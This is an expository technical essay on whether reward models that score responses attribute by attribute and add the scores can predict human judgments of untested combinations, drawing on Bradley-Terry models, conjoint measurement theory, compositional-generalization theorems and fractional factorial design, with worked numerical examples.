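# When reward models trained on separate attributes predict judgments of new combinations

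## Attribute scores, weights and the prediction of a whole

A reward model gives an AI system's response a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. People can compare only a tiny share of what a language model can write, so the procedure works only if the scores are right for responses that no person has looked at.

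Many reward models score a response separately on several attributes, such as accuracy, brevity and safety, and then add up the scores. An attribute is one respect in which responses differ, and a level is a value it can take, such as short or long. A profile is a complete combination of levels, one for each attribute. Ten attributes with three levels each give 59,049 profiles, and people can judge only some of them. The rest include many untested combinations, which are profiles whose levels each occur in the data but which nobody has judged as a whole. A model that adds up attribute scores assumes that the total predicts how people would judge these combinations.

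### From comparisons to a number

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual formula for turning such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

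Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 4 on one prompt need not mark a better response than a reward of 2 on another.

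Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias before comparing, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. They also stress that reward-model training data are sparse. A response typically appears in a single comparison, whereas one public arena that ranks chatbots has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison per response is too few to estimate a separate score for each, and such scores would not predict the score of a new response anyway.

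The solution is to predict the score from features of the response. Springall did this for the Bradley-Terry model in 1973 by making r a weighted sum of features. Fitting the model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference in features between the two items being compared. Most current reward models use a language model's internal representation of the text as their features. Attribute-wise models return to using a few features that a person can name.

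### Three ways to build a reward from attributes

One way to build a reward model from separate attributes is to attach scoring heads to a language model. A head is a small layer, usually linear, that turns the model's internal representation of a response into one attribute score. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, at least three annotators rated each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the researchers trained five heads to predict the ratings. Their single reward was 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which leaves out complexity and verbosity. They chose the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a released reward model that has heads for the same five attributes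 and combines their scores in a weighted sum.

The weights can be chosen without fitting them to data. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five heads on scores that two other language models had assigned for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. They averaged the heads' scores to get the reward, which gives each attribute a weight of one fifth. Weights can also vary with the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a model in which a small network reads the prompt and sets the weights of 19 heads.

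A developer can also skip the heads and ask an existing language model a separate question about each attribute, such as whether a response is easy to understand or whether it is biased. The replies become numerical features in a regression on people's choices between whole responses, and the regression sets the weight of each feature. This is Springall's regression with a language model supplying the features. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this method with 13 features.

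The third construction uses a rubric, a checklist of criteria on which a judge, usually a language model, scores a response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. A judge model then marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the normalized weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

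Here c is 1 for a criterion the response meets and 0 for one it misses, and w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. Other rubrics give mistakes a negative weight. *RAR^2* (2026) leaves negative weights out of the denominator, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does the same, then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

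Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), one important criterion (0.7) and one optional criterion (0.3), for a total weight of 3.0. A response that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. A response that misses one essential criterion but meets everything else scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3.0, which is also 0.67. The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. Using it to predict people's judgments assumes, without testing, that they would call these two responses equally good.

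Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, letting the model combine the criteria without the formula. But the sum is still the usual choice. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most work on rubrics has gone into writing better criteria, while the way of combining them has barely changed.

### The same arithmetic in marketing research

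Market researchers have long worked in the opposite direction, using conjoint analysis to estimate the value of each attribute level from people's judgments of whole profiles. For example, a researcher describes a dozen laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life, asks people to rate them or choose among them, and uses regression to estimate how much value each level adds, which is called its part-worth. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes the method as treating a product as a bundle of attributes and assuming that a consumer picks the bundle with the largest sum of part-worths. The assumption that a profile's value equals this sum is called additivity.

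Conjoint analysis estimates the value of each attribute from ratings of whole profiles, while attribute-wise reward models use scores on separate attributes to predict judgments of whole responses. A conjoint researcher can therefore check the sum of the attribute values against ratings already collected, but a developer who has only ratings of correctness and coherence can't check the sum of those scores until somebody judges whole responses.

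### Four answers and three errors

Suppose that a prompt has four possible answers: a plain one, one with added detail, one with added warmth, and one with both. People have judged the first three, and their values on the Bradley-Terry scale are these:

| | No added warmth | Added warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **No added detail** | 0 | 1 |
| **Added detail** | 2 | not judged |

Detail adds 2 and warmth adds 1, so additivity predicts 3 for the answer with both. Suppose people give it 1.5 instead. The gap is an interaction, which means that one attribute's effect depends on the level of another. Its size is 1.5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1.5. Warmth raises the value of a plain answer by 1 but lowers that of a detailed answer by 0.5, perhaps because the friendly remarks get in the way of readers who want the details.

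The additive model predicts that 73% of people prefer the detailed, warm answer to the one that is only detailed. The true figure is 38%, so the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. A milder interaction would do less harm. If people had scored the combination 2.5, 62% would prefer it. The model's prediction of 73% would still be too high, but it would rank the two answers correctly, which is enough for picking the best response, as Sun and colleagues argue.

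A prediction of 3 where people give 1.5 can come about in different ways, and the remedy depends on which.

The attribute scores may be wrong. Suppose the scorer credits the combined answer with all of its added detail, but readers find only a quarter of it because pleasantries have replaced the rest. The true value is then 2 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and the error comes from the detail score rather than from adding the attributes. Human annotators also disagree about attributes. In HelpSteer2, their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, reached 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, even after heavy filtering. Some of this disagreement is noise, which averages out over repeated ratings. *RAR^2* separates such noise in a judge's verdicts on one response from stable differences between responses. A scorer that consistently misjudges a particular combination is a worse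 problem, because more ratings from the same scorer will not reveal the error.

The weights may be wrong. Suppose a developer took the weights 2 and 1 from other prompts, but on this prompt people value detail at 1 and warmth at 0.5. The combined answer is again worth 1.5, and the model again predicts 3. This time the model also misses on the two answers with a single addition, so the developer can see the error before anyone judges the combination. Weights can be hard to estimate even with plenty of data. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, so few responses are strong on one and weak on the other. Quite different splits of the weight between them would therefore probably fit those ratings about equally well.

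The combination rule, which is the function that turns attribute scores into one overall score, may instead be wrong. In that case, the scores are accurate and the weights match what people give for each addition alone, but people still give 1.5 to the answer with both. No choice of weights fixes this. The best additive fit to all four values, by least squares, has main effects of 1.25 for detail and 0.25 for warmth, where a main effect is the effect of changing one attribute averaged over the levels of the others. That fit is off by 0.375 on all four values, and it still wrongly ranks the detailed, warm answer above the detailed one.

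Adding up scores may be the wrong rule for some rubrics. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores dependencies among the criteria. For instance, an answer might earn credit for clearly explaining a dose that it got wrong. One alternative is a conjunctive rule, which gives credit only when an answer satisfies every attribute in a group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues for such rules after finding that training on a sum made medical answers less appropriate.

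In practice, errors in the weights are hard to separate from errors in the scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that express each verdict as a degree of confidence. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average score of responses that meet it and the average score of responses that do not. A criterion's real influence on the reward is its assigned weight times this gap. With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gaps averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal assigned weights had quite unequal influence. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores and make every gap equal, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. They counted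 a ranking as correct if it followed the number of criteria each response truly met. This assumes an equally weighted sum, so the experiment cannot show whether people would rank the responses that way.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

For separate attribute scores to predict people's judgments of a combination that nobody has judged, the scorers must stay accurate on that combination, the weights must still apply to it, and people must combine the attributes roughly as the formula does. Meeting one of these conditions is no evidence about whether the others are met. Two errors can also cancel and make a bad model look good.

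Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Proofs show what follows about untested combinations if additivity or some looser condition holds. Research on the design of experiments (a design is the set of profiles or comparisons chosen for people to judge) shows which interactions a given set of judgments could reveal; the three judged answers in the table could reveal none. Experiments on human judgment test the combination rule directly by having people rate attributes together and apart. Conjoint analysts have checked their predictions against profiles they left out of the fitting and against people's later choices. For reward models, researchers have tested attribute scorers and compared scoring rules on preference data. Training runs are the harshest test, because a language model trained to raise a sum moves toward whatever combinations score highest, including ones absent from the judgments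 used to set the weights.

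## What can be proved about untested combinations

Even if the attribute scores are accurate, two problems remain. People's preferences may not follow any sum of attribute values, and if they do, many different sums may fit their judgments of the tested combinations. Measurement theorists worked on the first problem in the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on the second, largely since 2022.

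### When preferences add up

When people say which of two answers is better, or that the two are equally good, their judgments give an order but no numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu (1960) and, independently, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey (1964) worked out the conditions under which such an order comes from a sum. For two attributes, this means there are numbers f for the levels of one attribute and g for the levels of the other such that people always prefer the combination with the larger f + g. The conditions concern only the order, so nobody has to measure either attribute beforehand.

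Independence requires that people order two levels of one attribute the same way whatever the level of the other. If they prefer warm answers to cold ones when both are short, they must also prefer warm answers when both are long. Any sum of separate numbers for warmth and length has this property, because the number for length is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The detailed, warm answer worth 1.5 in the earlier example breaks independence, since warmth made the plain answer better and the detailed one worse.

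Independence is not enough, though. Suppose people rank nine answers, which combine three amounts of detail with three tones, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Cold | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Full** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Yet no sum produces this order. The brief neutral answer (3) beats the medium cold one (2), and the medium warm answer (8) beats the full neutral one (7). If a sum were at work, this would mean that

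f(brief) + g(neutral) > f(medium) + g(cold)

f(medium) + g(warm) > f(full) + g(neutral)

Add the two lines. Both f(medium) and g(neutral) now appear on each side, and cancelling them leaves

f(brief) + g(warm) > f(full) + g(cold)

But people ranked the brief warm answer (4) below the full cold one (5). Double cancellation rules this out by requiring the third inequality to hold whenever the first two do. Checking it takes three levels of each attribute, so a researcher who tests warmth and detail only as present or absent will never see a violation.

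The other two conditions are more technical. Solvability requires that any change in one attribute can be exactly offset by some change in the other. If an answer loses detail, for example, some warmer tone restores its old value. The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences, so small improvements in tone, each of equal value, must eventually add up to more than any given gain in detail. Someone who puts safety first and uses brevity only to break ties violates the condition if safety varies continuously, because no amount of brevity makes up for even a tiny loss of safety.

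If an order meets all four conditions, f and g exist and are unique except for the choice of zero points and a common unit. Debreu showed that double cancellation is unnecessary when three or more attributes matter. Continuity is then enough, provided that people's preferences over any group of attributes never depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes.

Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria do not satisfy solvability, since a response cannot partly meet a criterion to compensate for something else, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. For finite tables, the logician Dana Scott gave a series of increasingly long cancellation conditions in 1964. A computer can also search directly for weights that satisfy every observed inequality. The Archimedean condition is not a problem here, because a developer who wants safety to take strict priority can give it a weight larger than all the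 other weights combined. The rubric weights that Gunjal and colleagues set by hand do not do this for essential criteria, so one important and one optional criterion together could make up for an essential one.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Because these conditions concern only order, the scale of value can be stretched or squeezed without affecting them. This can remove some interactions. Suppose a plain answer is worth 1, warmth doubles an answer's value and detail triples it. The plain, warm, detailed, and warm and detailed answers are then worth 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, their values are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79. The last is the sum of the two before it, so the interaction is zero. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023)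 uses the same step for image generation. When a known one-to-one function such as the exponential is applied to a sum, the function can be undone to recover the sum.

The milder interaction in the earlier example can also be removed. The plain answer was worth 0, the warm one 1, the detailed one 2, and the detailed, warm one 2.5. Doubling all distances above 2 turns the 2.5 into the 3 that additivity predicts. But if the detailed, warm answer is worth 1.5, no order-preserving transformation can remove the interaction. Any such transformation keeps this answer below the merely detailed one, while an additive score must put it above because warmth improves the plain answer.

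Reversals like this one are irremovable, and so are violations of double cancellation, which can occur even in a table with no reversals. A strict conjunctive rule is also irremovable. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is both correct and clear, and 0 otherwise. Clarity then raises the value of correct answers but not of wrong ones, whereas in a sum it would add the same amount to both. If wrong answers were instead worth 1 when unclear and 2 when clear, and correct ones 10 and 20, the values would be products, and taking logarithms would turn them into sums. So in principle it matters a great deal whether people give wrong answers almost no credit or none at all, but the difference would be hard to detect in noisy ratings.

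The Bradley-Terry model takes away the freedom to stretch the scale. Under it,

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who prefer A. Choice shares therefore fix every reward except for one added constant. (The model is itself an assumption. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C.) A removable interaction now becomes an error in the predicted shares, as when the additive model predicted 73% and the true figure was 62%. A developer can keep the sum and bend it afterwards, setting the reward to h(sum) for some rising curve h. But single changes from a baseline can't reveal the shape of h, because any bend in it could equally well be a bend in the part-worths. Learning h takes judgments of combinations.

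Removable interactions do no harm when a developer uses rewards only to pick the best of several responses. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, and removable interactions can change which language model has the highest average. In the example with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 2.5, the warm answer is worth 1, the detailed answer 2 and the combined answer 2.5, but the additive model predicts 3 for the combined answer. A language model that always writes the detailed answer averages 2. One that writes the warm answer 40% of the time and the combined answer 60% of the time averages 1.9, but the additive model predicts 2.2 and so favors the worse language model.

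The fixed scale makes additivity easier to test. If 73% of people prefer the warm version of a plain answer, additivity requires that 73% also prefer the warm version of a detailed answer. A researcher can check this with just four answers, but could detect only a violation of independence if all they had was the ranking of those answers.

### Which judgments determine the rest

Now assume that value really is a sum. Whether the judged combinations determine the others depends on how they overlap. Suppose people have judged four of nine answers:

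| | Plain | Warm | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **Medium** | 2 | ? | ? |
| **Long** | ? | ? | 4 |

In a graph of the tested combinations, each of the six levels is a dot, and a line joins two dots if people have judged the answer that has both levels. Short, medium, plain and warm form one connected group, while long and formal connect only to each other.

Within the group of four, the judged answers determine the worth of every combination. We can set the part-worth of short to 0, because adding a constant to all the lengths and subtracting it from all the tones leaves every sum unchanged. The judged answers then make plain worth 0, warm 1 and medium 2, so a medium warm answer is worth 3. More generally, each judged answer gives the sum of two part-worths, so if we know one, we can work out the other and follow the line to the next level. If the lines connect all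 the levels, we can find every part-worth this way, and therefore the worth of every untested combination.

If the graph falls into separate pieces, the walk cannot cross between them, and some predictions are left undetermined. Adding any number t to the part-worth of long and subtracting it from the part-worth of formal keeps the long formal answer at 4 and changes no other judged answer, but it raises the prediction for a long plain answer by t. If formality adds nothing, length must add 4, and the long plain answer scores 2 more than the medium plain one. If formality adds 3, length adds only 1, and the medium plain answer scores higher. The judgments in the table fit both cases equally well. Judging one more answer, such as the short formal one, would determine the values of all nine combinations.

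The judgments therefore determine an additive function of two attributes everywhere if and only if the graph is connected. Dong and Ma (2022) had already shown in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that a connected graph makes some prediction of unseen pairs possible. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compositional Risk Minimization* that the judgments determine all combinations whose levels lie in the same piece of the graph, and only those. With d levels of each attribute, 2d − 1 well-placed judgments can determine all d² combinations.

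For any number of attributes, the data determine the value of an untested profile if its levels are a weighted combination of the levels of judged profiles, where weights may be negative but must sum to 1. For example, medium warm is medium plain plus short warm minus short plain. With more than two attributes, an unbroken chain of judged profiles that share levels is no longer enough. If every short answer in the data is warm and every long one is cold, overlap on a third attribute cannot separate the value of length from that of tone.

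If additivity holds, far fewer judgments are needed than there are profiles. With ten attributes of three levels each, 21 well-chosen judgments without noise determine the scores of all 59,049 profiles. For profiles drawn at random, with m attributes of d levels each, Mahajan and colleagues proved that 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) draws suffice with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. For the ten attributes and a probability of 95%, this is about 1,450 draws. The number actually needed is probably much lower, because the proof uses a crude inequality, but noise in the judgments raises it.

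The simplest way to choose the 21 profiles is to start from a baseline and vary one attribute at a time. This gives the baseline itself and 20 single changes, just enough to fix the part-worths. It also leaves nothing with which to test additivity. There are as many unknowns as judgments, so the additive model reproduces every judgment perfectly, whatever people would say about combinations. In the graph for two attributes, such a design has no closed loop. Once an additional judgment closes a loop, the values around it, added and subtracted in turn, must come to zero, as in

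both − detailed − warm + plain = 0

The three judged answers in the earlier example form no such loop.

With preference data, the constant in the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons on one prompt can make up for those missing on another only if the part-worths are the same on both prompts, which is a further assumption.

### Why separate comparisons leave the weights open

Suppose that, instead of judging whole answers as before, people judge separately which response is more accurate and which is shorter. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each set of judgments gives every response an accuracy score and a brevity score. However much data we collect, we can't tell from these scores how much accuracy people would give up for brevity.

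The argument is short. Write s₁ for accuracy and s₂ for brevity. The probability that people call A more accurate depends only on s₁(A) − s₁(B), and the probability that they call it shorter depends only on s₂(A) − s₂(B). The weights w₁ and w₂ appear only when people say which response is better overall:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + w₂ × (s₂(A) − s₂(B))

Every pair of weights therefore fits the judgments of separate attributes equally well. Suppose response A scores 1 point higher on accuracy and response B scores 1 point higher on brevity. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, 73% of people should prefer A, but only 27% should if the weights are swapped.

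The attribute scores don't justify weighting the attributes equally, though equal weights may turn out to be right. Suppose 95% of people say that A is shorter, a lead of 3, while 73% say that B is more accurate, a lead of 1. Adding the scores with equal weights puts A ahead by 2, which predicts that 88% of people will prefer A. But the lead of 3 measures how easily people see the difference in length, and they may hardly care about that difference. The same objection applies to the equal weights in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, whose scores came from language models' ratings.

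Comparing one attribute at a time can also fail to show that people don't always prefer more of it. People can reliably say that 400 words is longer than 200 and 200 longer than 100, even if they like 200 best.

Some judgments of whole responses are therefore necessary, but not many. Each comparison of two whole responses gives one equation like the one above, with the log-odds of people's choices on the left. Ten attributes have ten weights, so ten equations are enough if the choice shares are exact and no equation follows from the others. The two responses may differ in just one attribute, as long as people judge which is better overall and not, for example, only which is shorter. HelpSteer2's weights came from overall judgments of this kind.

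### What the machine-learning theorems require

Real attribute scores are often continuous, and the mix of scores differs between old and new responses. Dong and Ma proved a result for functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each term can be any function of its own feature or group of features. Such a model, fitted to one mix of inputs, also predicts well on another if each feature alone has roughly the same distribution in both, even when the features occur together in very different ways. The covariance matrix of the features must also be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly a combination of the others. They point out that without such restrictions, even a two-layer neural network is not guaranteed to predict well outside its training data.

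The helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.94, which comes close to violating the condition on covariance. If both ratings are scaled to have variance 1 and a model overweights helpfulness and underweights correctness by the same amount δ, its mean squared error is 0.12δ² on responses like those in the data. On responses where the two attributes are uncorrelated, the error is 2δ², about 17 times as large. A weighting error too small to notice in the data can therefore become serious when the attributes are less correlated. *Engression* (2023) notes that Dong and Ma's result concerns average performance over the new mix. A reward model that satisfied all their assumptions could still badly misjudge a rare combination.

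The combination rule need not be a sum if the developer knows what it is. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider any smooth rule that combines the outputs of separate component functions. They proved that a model which matches the truth on its training data also matches it on new combinations if four further conditions hold:

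- The model uses the true combination rule.
- Every level in the new combinations occurs somewhere in the training data.
- The training data vary enough to reveal the effect of every component.
- The model's components agree with the true ones at one starting point.

In their experiment, building the true combination rule into a neural network greatly improved its performance across all combinations. The networks learned to draw pictures of two small shapes from a description of each shape's position, size, form and color. In training, one shape always stayed at a base setting while the other varied, as in the one-at-a-time design. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on pictures like those it had trained on, meaning it explained 95% of the variation. Over all combinations its R² was −0.5, which is worse than guessing the average picture every time. A network with a built-in rule for correctly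 overlaying the shapes scored 0.96 on familiar pictures and 0.95 over all combinations.

For a reward model, the first condition is the hardest to meet because nobody knows the combination rule. The requirement on variation also makes the choice of baseline important. Suppose that value is accuracy times clarity, each between 0 and 1. If both start at 0, a developer who raises one at a time will see no change in value, because the other is still 0, and will learn nothing about either attribute. From a good baseline, the same number of judgments reveals the effect of each. If the rule is a sum, the choice of baseline doesn't matter.

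The separate attributes can't be recovered from people's overall ratings alone, so they must come from another source. Something similar is possible for images. Lachapelle and colleagues studied decoders, functions that turn a hidden description into an image, assuming that the image is a sum of parts and that each part depends on its own block of the description. In their example, a model that has never seen two balls both high up can still generate that picture. It can also separate the hidden blocks from images alone, although it may swap their labels, and the quantities within a block may stay mixed together. But the theorem requires a one-to-one match between descriptions and outputs, and rewards don't meet this condition because a reward is a single number that countless mixtures of accuracy and brevity can produce.

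### What flexible models do with unseen pairs

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved that a large class of flexible models cannot extend an interaction to a pair of attribute levels absent from the training data. They studied kernel models, which predict the value of a new item from its similarity to each training item, and assumed that similarity depends only on how many levels two items share. A developer who doubts that the attributes' effects simply add therefore can't rely on such a model to learn the right interactions for untested pairs.

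With two attributes, the prediction for a new pair of levels is a sum of part-worths because every training item shares at most one level with that pair. The sum consists of a constant, a contribution from the training items that share the first level, and a contribution from those that share the second. The model can fit any interaction on the training pairs because its predictions there include one more term, which is absent for untested pairs.

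With three or more attributes, the prediction also includes a term for every partial combination that occurred in training, a property called conjunction-wise additivity. In one task, for example, a context determines which of two features decides the answer. A kernel model can in principle handle new pairs of features in this task, as long as it has seen each feature in each context. Weights that change with the type of prompt, as in ArmoRM, have the same structure. If the data include medical prompts with warm answers and medical prompts with long answers, the model may correctly judge a long, warm answer to a medical prompt even though that combination is untested. But it can't predict an interaction between warmth and length themselves if the two never occurred together in training.

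These models cannot learn matching either. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that they cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C. If people like an answer's tone to match the question's, the value of each tone depends on the question's tone, and adding a fixed number for each tone does not capture this.

Even where the right answer is a sum of this kind, they found two ways for a model to miss it. It can partly memorize its training items instead of fully using the rule, or it can rely on a chance correlation between one attribute and the target. Several kinds of deep image networks behaved as the theory predicts. The theorem does not strictly cover a reward model fine-tuned from a language model, because fine-tuning changes the internal representation, which probably places "warm" closer to "friendly" than to "curt". The theorem is still a reason to doubt that a more flexible model can make up for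 missing judgments.

The theorems so far take the attribute levels as given. Mahajan and colleagues deal with the earlier step of reading the attributes off a text or an image. They describe how well an input fits each attribute level by a number called an energy, lower for a better fit, and assume that the probability of an input x with levels z₁, z₂, … is proportional to

exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂) − …)

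For responses, this means the evidence that a text is detailed is the same function of the text, apart from a constant, whether the tone is warm or cold. Suppose this holds, each combination produces the same kinds of text in training and in use, and the classifier is exactly right on the training combinations. Then their method also identifies the attributes correctly in every combination that the weighted-combination rule above allows. They proved that the data do not determine the answer for combinations outside that set.

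One test of the method removed one combination at a time from the training data. In one dataset, a classifier decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions tend to contain words such as "not". With every combination present in training, an ordinary classifier was right 68% of the time on its worst combination. With one missing, the average fell to 7.5%, while the new method's accuracy fell from 75% to 59%. An attribute scorer can therefore fail on a new combination even before its scores are added up. Assuming the right structure prevents much of the loss in accuracy, but not all.

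### Interactions from single changes

A one-at-a-time design cannot reveal interactions if each judgment supplies only an average value. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that the spread of the outcomes can sometimes supply the missing information. Its model adds single-attribute effects to interaction terms of the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise), where the noise enters before the curve g is applied.

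For example, suppose the outcome is exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε is noise centered on 0. When only x₁ varies, the median outcome is exp(x₁). The additive rule exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) − 1 + ε gives the same medians for every single change, but when both attributes are 1, the median is 7.4 under the exponential rule and 4.4 under the additive rule. Single changes can still distinguish the two rules because the spreads differ. Under the exponential rule, raising ε from 0 to 1 raises the outcome from 1 to 2.7 at the baseline, and from 2.7 to 7.4 when x₁ is 1. Under the additive rule, it adds 1 in both cases. The noise pushes the exponential into a range that the attributes reach only in combination. If the noise were added after the exponential is taken, as in exp(x₁ + x₂) + ε, single changes would produce exactly the same data as the additive rule.

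Šola and colleagues proved that, under strong assumptions, the full distribution of outcomes for single changes determines the distribution for every combination. The interaction terms together must rise steadily with the noise, each term must involve a different set of attributes, and the noise must enter different terms through functions that grow at different rates. These functions must be built from exponentials, which excludes polynomials such as the square. The neural networks they use in practice do not enforce all of these conditions.

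The results are mixed. In one collection of drug tests on cancer cells, the proposed method was trained on 11,856 measurements of single drugs and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. Its mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for an additive neural network. These errors are in units of the training data's variance, so an error near 1 means that a typical prediction missed by about one standard deviation. In a second, much larger collection, the additive network did better, at 0.73 against 0.82. The proposed method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks that involved tuning a neural network's settings, with 39 training measurements per task.

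To use this approach, a developer would need many people's graded ratings of each single change, and reason to believe that differences between people take effect before the attributes combine. Pairwise preference data analyzed with the Bradley-Terry model do not meet these requirements. The derivation by Sun and colleagues adds each annotator's bias to a response's value after the attributes have combined, and in that case ratings of single changes provide no information about interactions.

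## How the choice of tested combinations limits prediction

Researchers need people's judgments of combinations to learn about interactions, except under special conditions like those Šola and colleagues assumed. People can judge only a few combinations, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Statisticians developed much of the theory of how to choose them for farm and factory experiments, and conjoint analysts later adopted it.

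### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design contains every profile, meaning every combination of attribute levels. Three attributes with two levels each give eight profiles, and the values of all eight determine every main effect and every interaction. With more attributes, researchers can test only some of the profiles, which makes the design a fractional factorial.

Researchers usually want the fraction to be balanced and orthogonal. In a balanced design, each level of an attribute occurs equally often. In an orthogonal design, the attributes are uncorrelated across the tested profiles, as they are when every pairing of levels from two attributes occurs equally often. Orthogonality avoids close correlations like those in HelpSteer2's ratings, but it does not prevent aliasing, in which two effects produce exactly the same pattern in the data, so no analysis can tell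 them apart.

Suppose an answer either has or lacks sources (a), detail (b) and clear organization (c). Each attribute is coded +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the true value of an answer is

a + b + c + 0.5bc

Organization adds 3 to the value of a detailed answer but only 1 to that of a brief one. A researcher tests the four profiles for which a × b × c = +1 and fits an additive model to their values:

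| Sources (a) | Detail (b) | Organization (c) | Tested | True value | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | yes | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | no | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | no | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | no | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | no | −2.5 | −3.5 |

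The tested profiles are balanced and orthogonal, and the additive model 1.5a + b + c fits them perfectly, but it is off by 1 on every untested profile. In all four tested profiles, a equals b × c, so the model's weight on sources (a) includes the 0.5 that belongs to the interaction between b and c. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes the same problem in an experiment where the third factor always equals the product of the first two. Asking more people about the same four profiles would make the estimated weight of 1.5 more precise but would not correct it.

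The error also changes rankings. When both answers are disorganized, people prefer a brief one with sources (−0.5) to a detailed one without (−1.5). The model applies the same preference to organized answers and predicts that 73% of people will choose the one with sources, but only 27% do. Stretching the scale cannot correct this reversal.

Had the researcher tested the other four profiles, a would have equaled −bc, and the fitted weight on a would have been 0.5. The true weight is the average of 1.5 and 0.5, and the interaction is half their difference, so separating the true weight from the interaction requires both halves of the design. Changing one attribute at a time from the plainest answer gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with predictions that are exactly right for two of the four untested profiles and too low by 2 for the other two. This method is also noisier, because each weight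 comes from two judgments instead of four, which doubles its variance.

Researchers grade fractional designs by their resolution. According to the primer *Discrete choice experiments*, main effects are aliases of two-way interactions in a resolution 3 design, such as the one in the table. In a resolution 4 design, two-way interactions are aliases only of one another, and a resolution 5 design also separates two-way interactions from one another. Ten attributes with two levels each give 1,024 possible profiles, of which the usual resolution 3 fraction includes 16 and the usual resolution 5 fraction includes 128.

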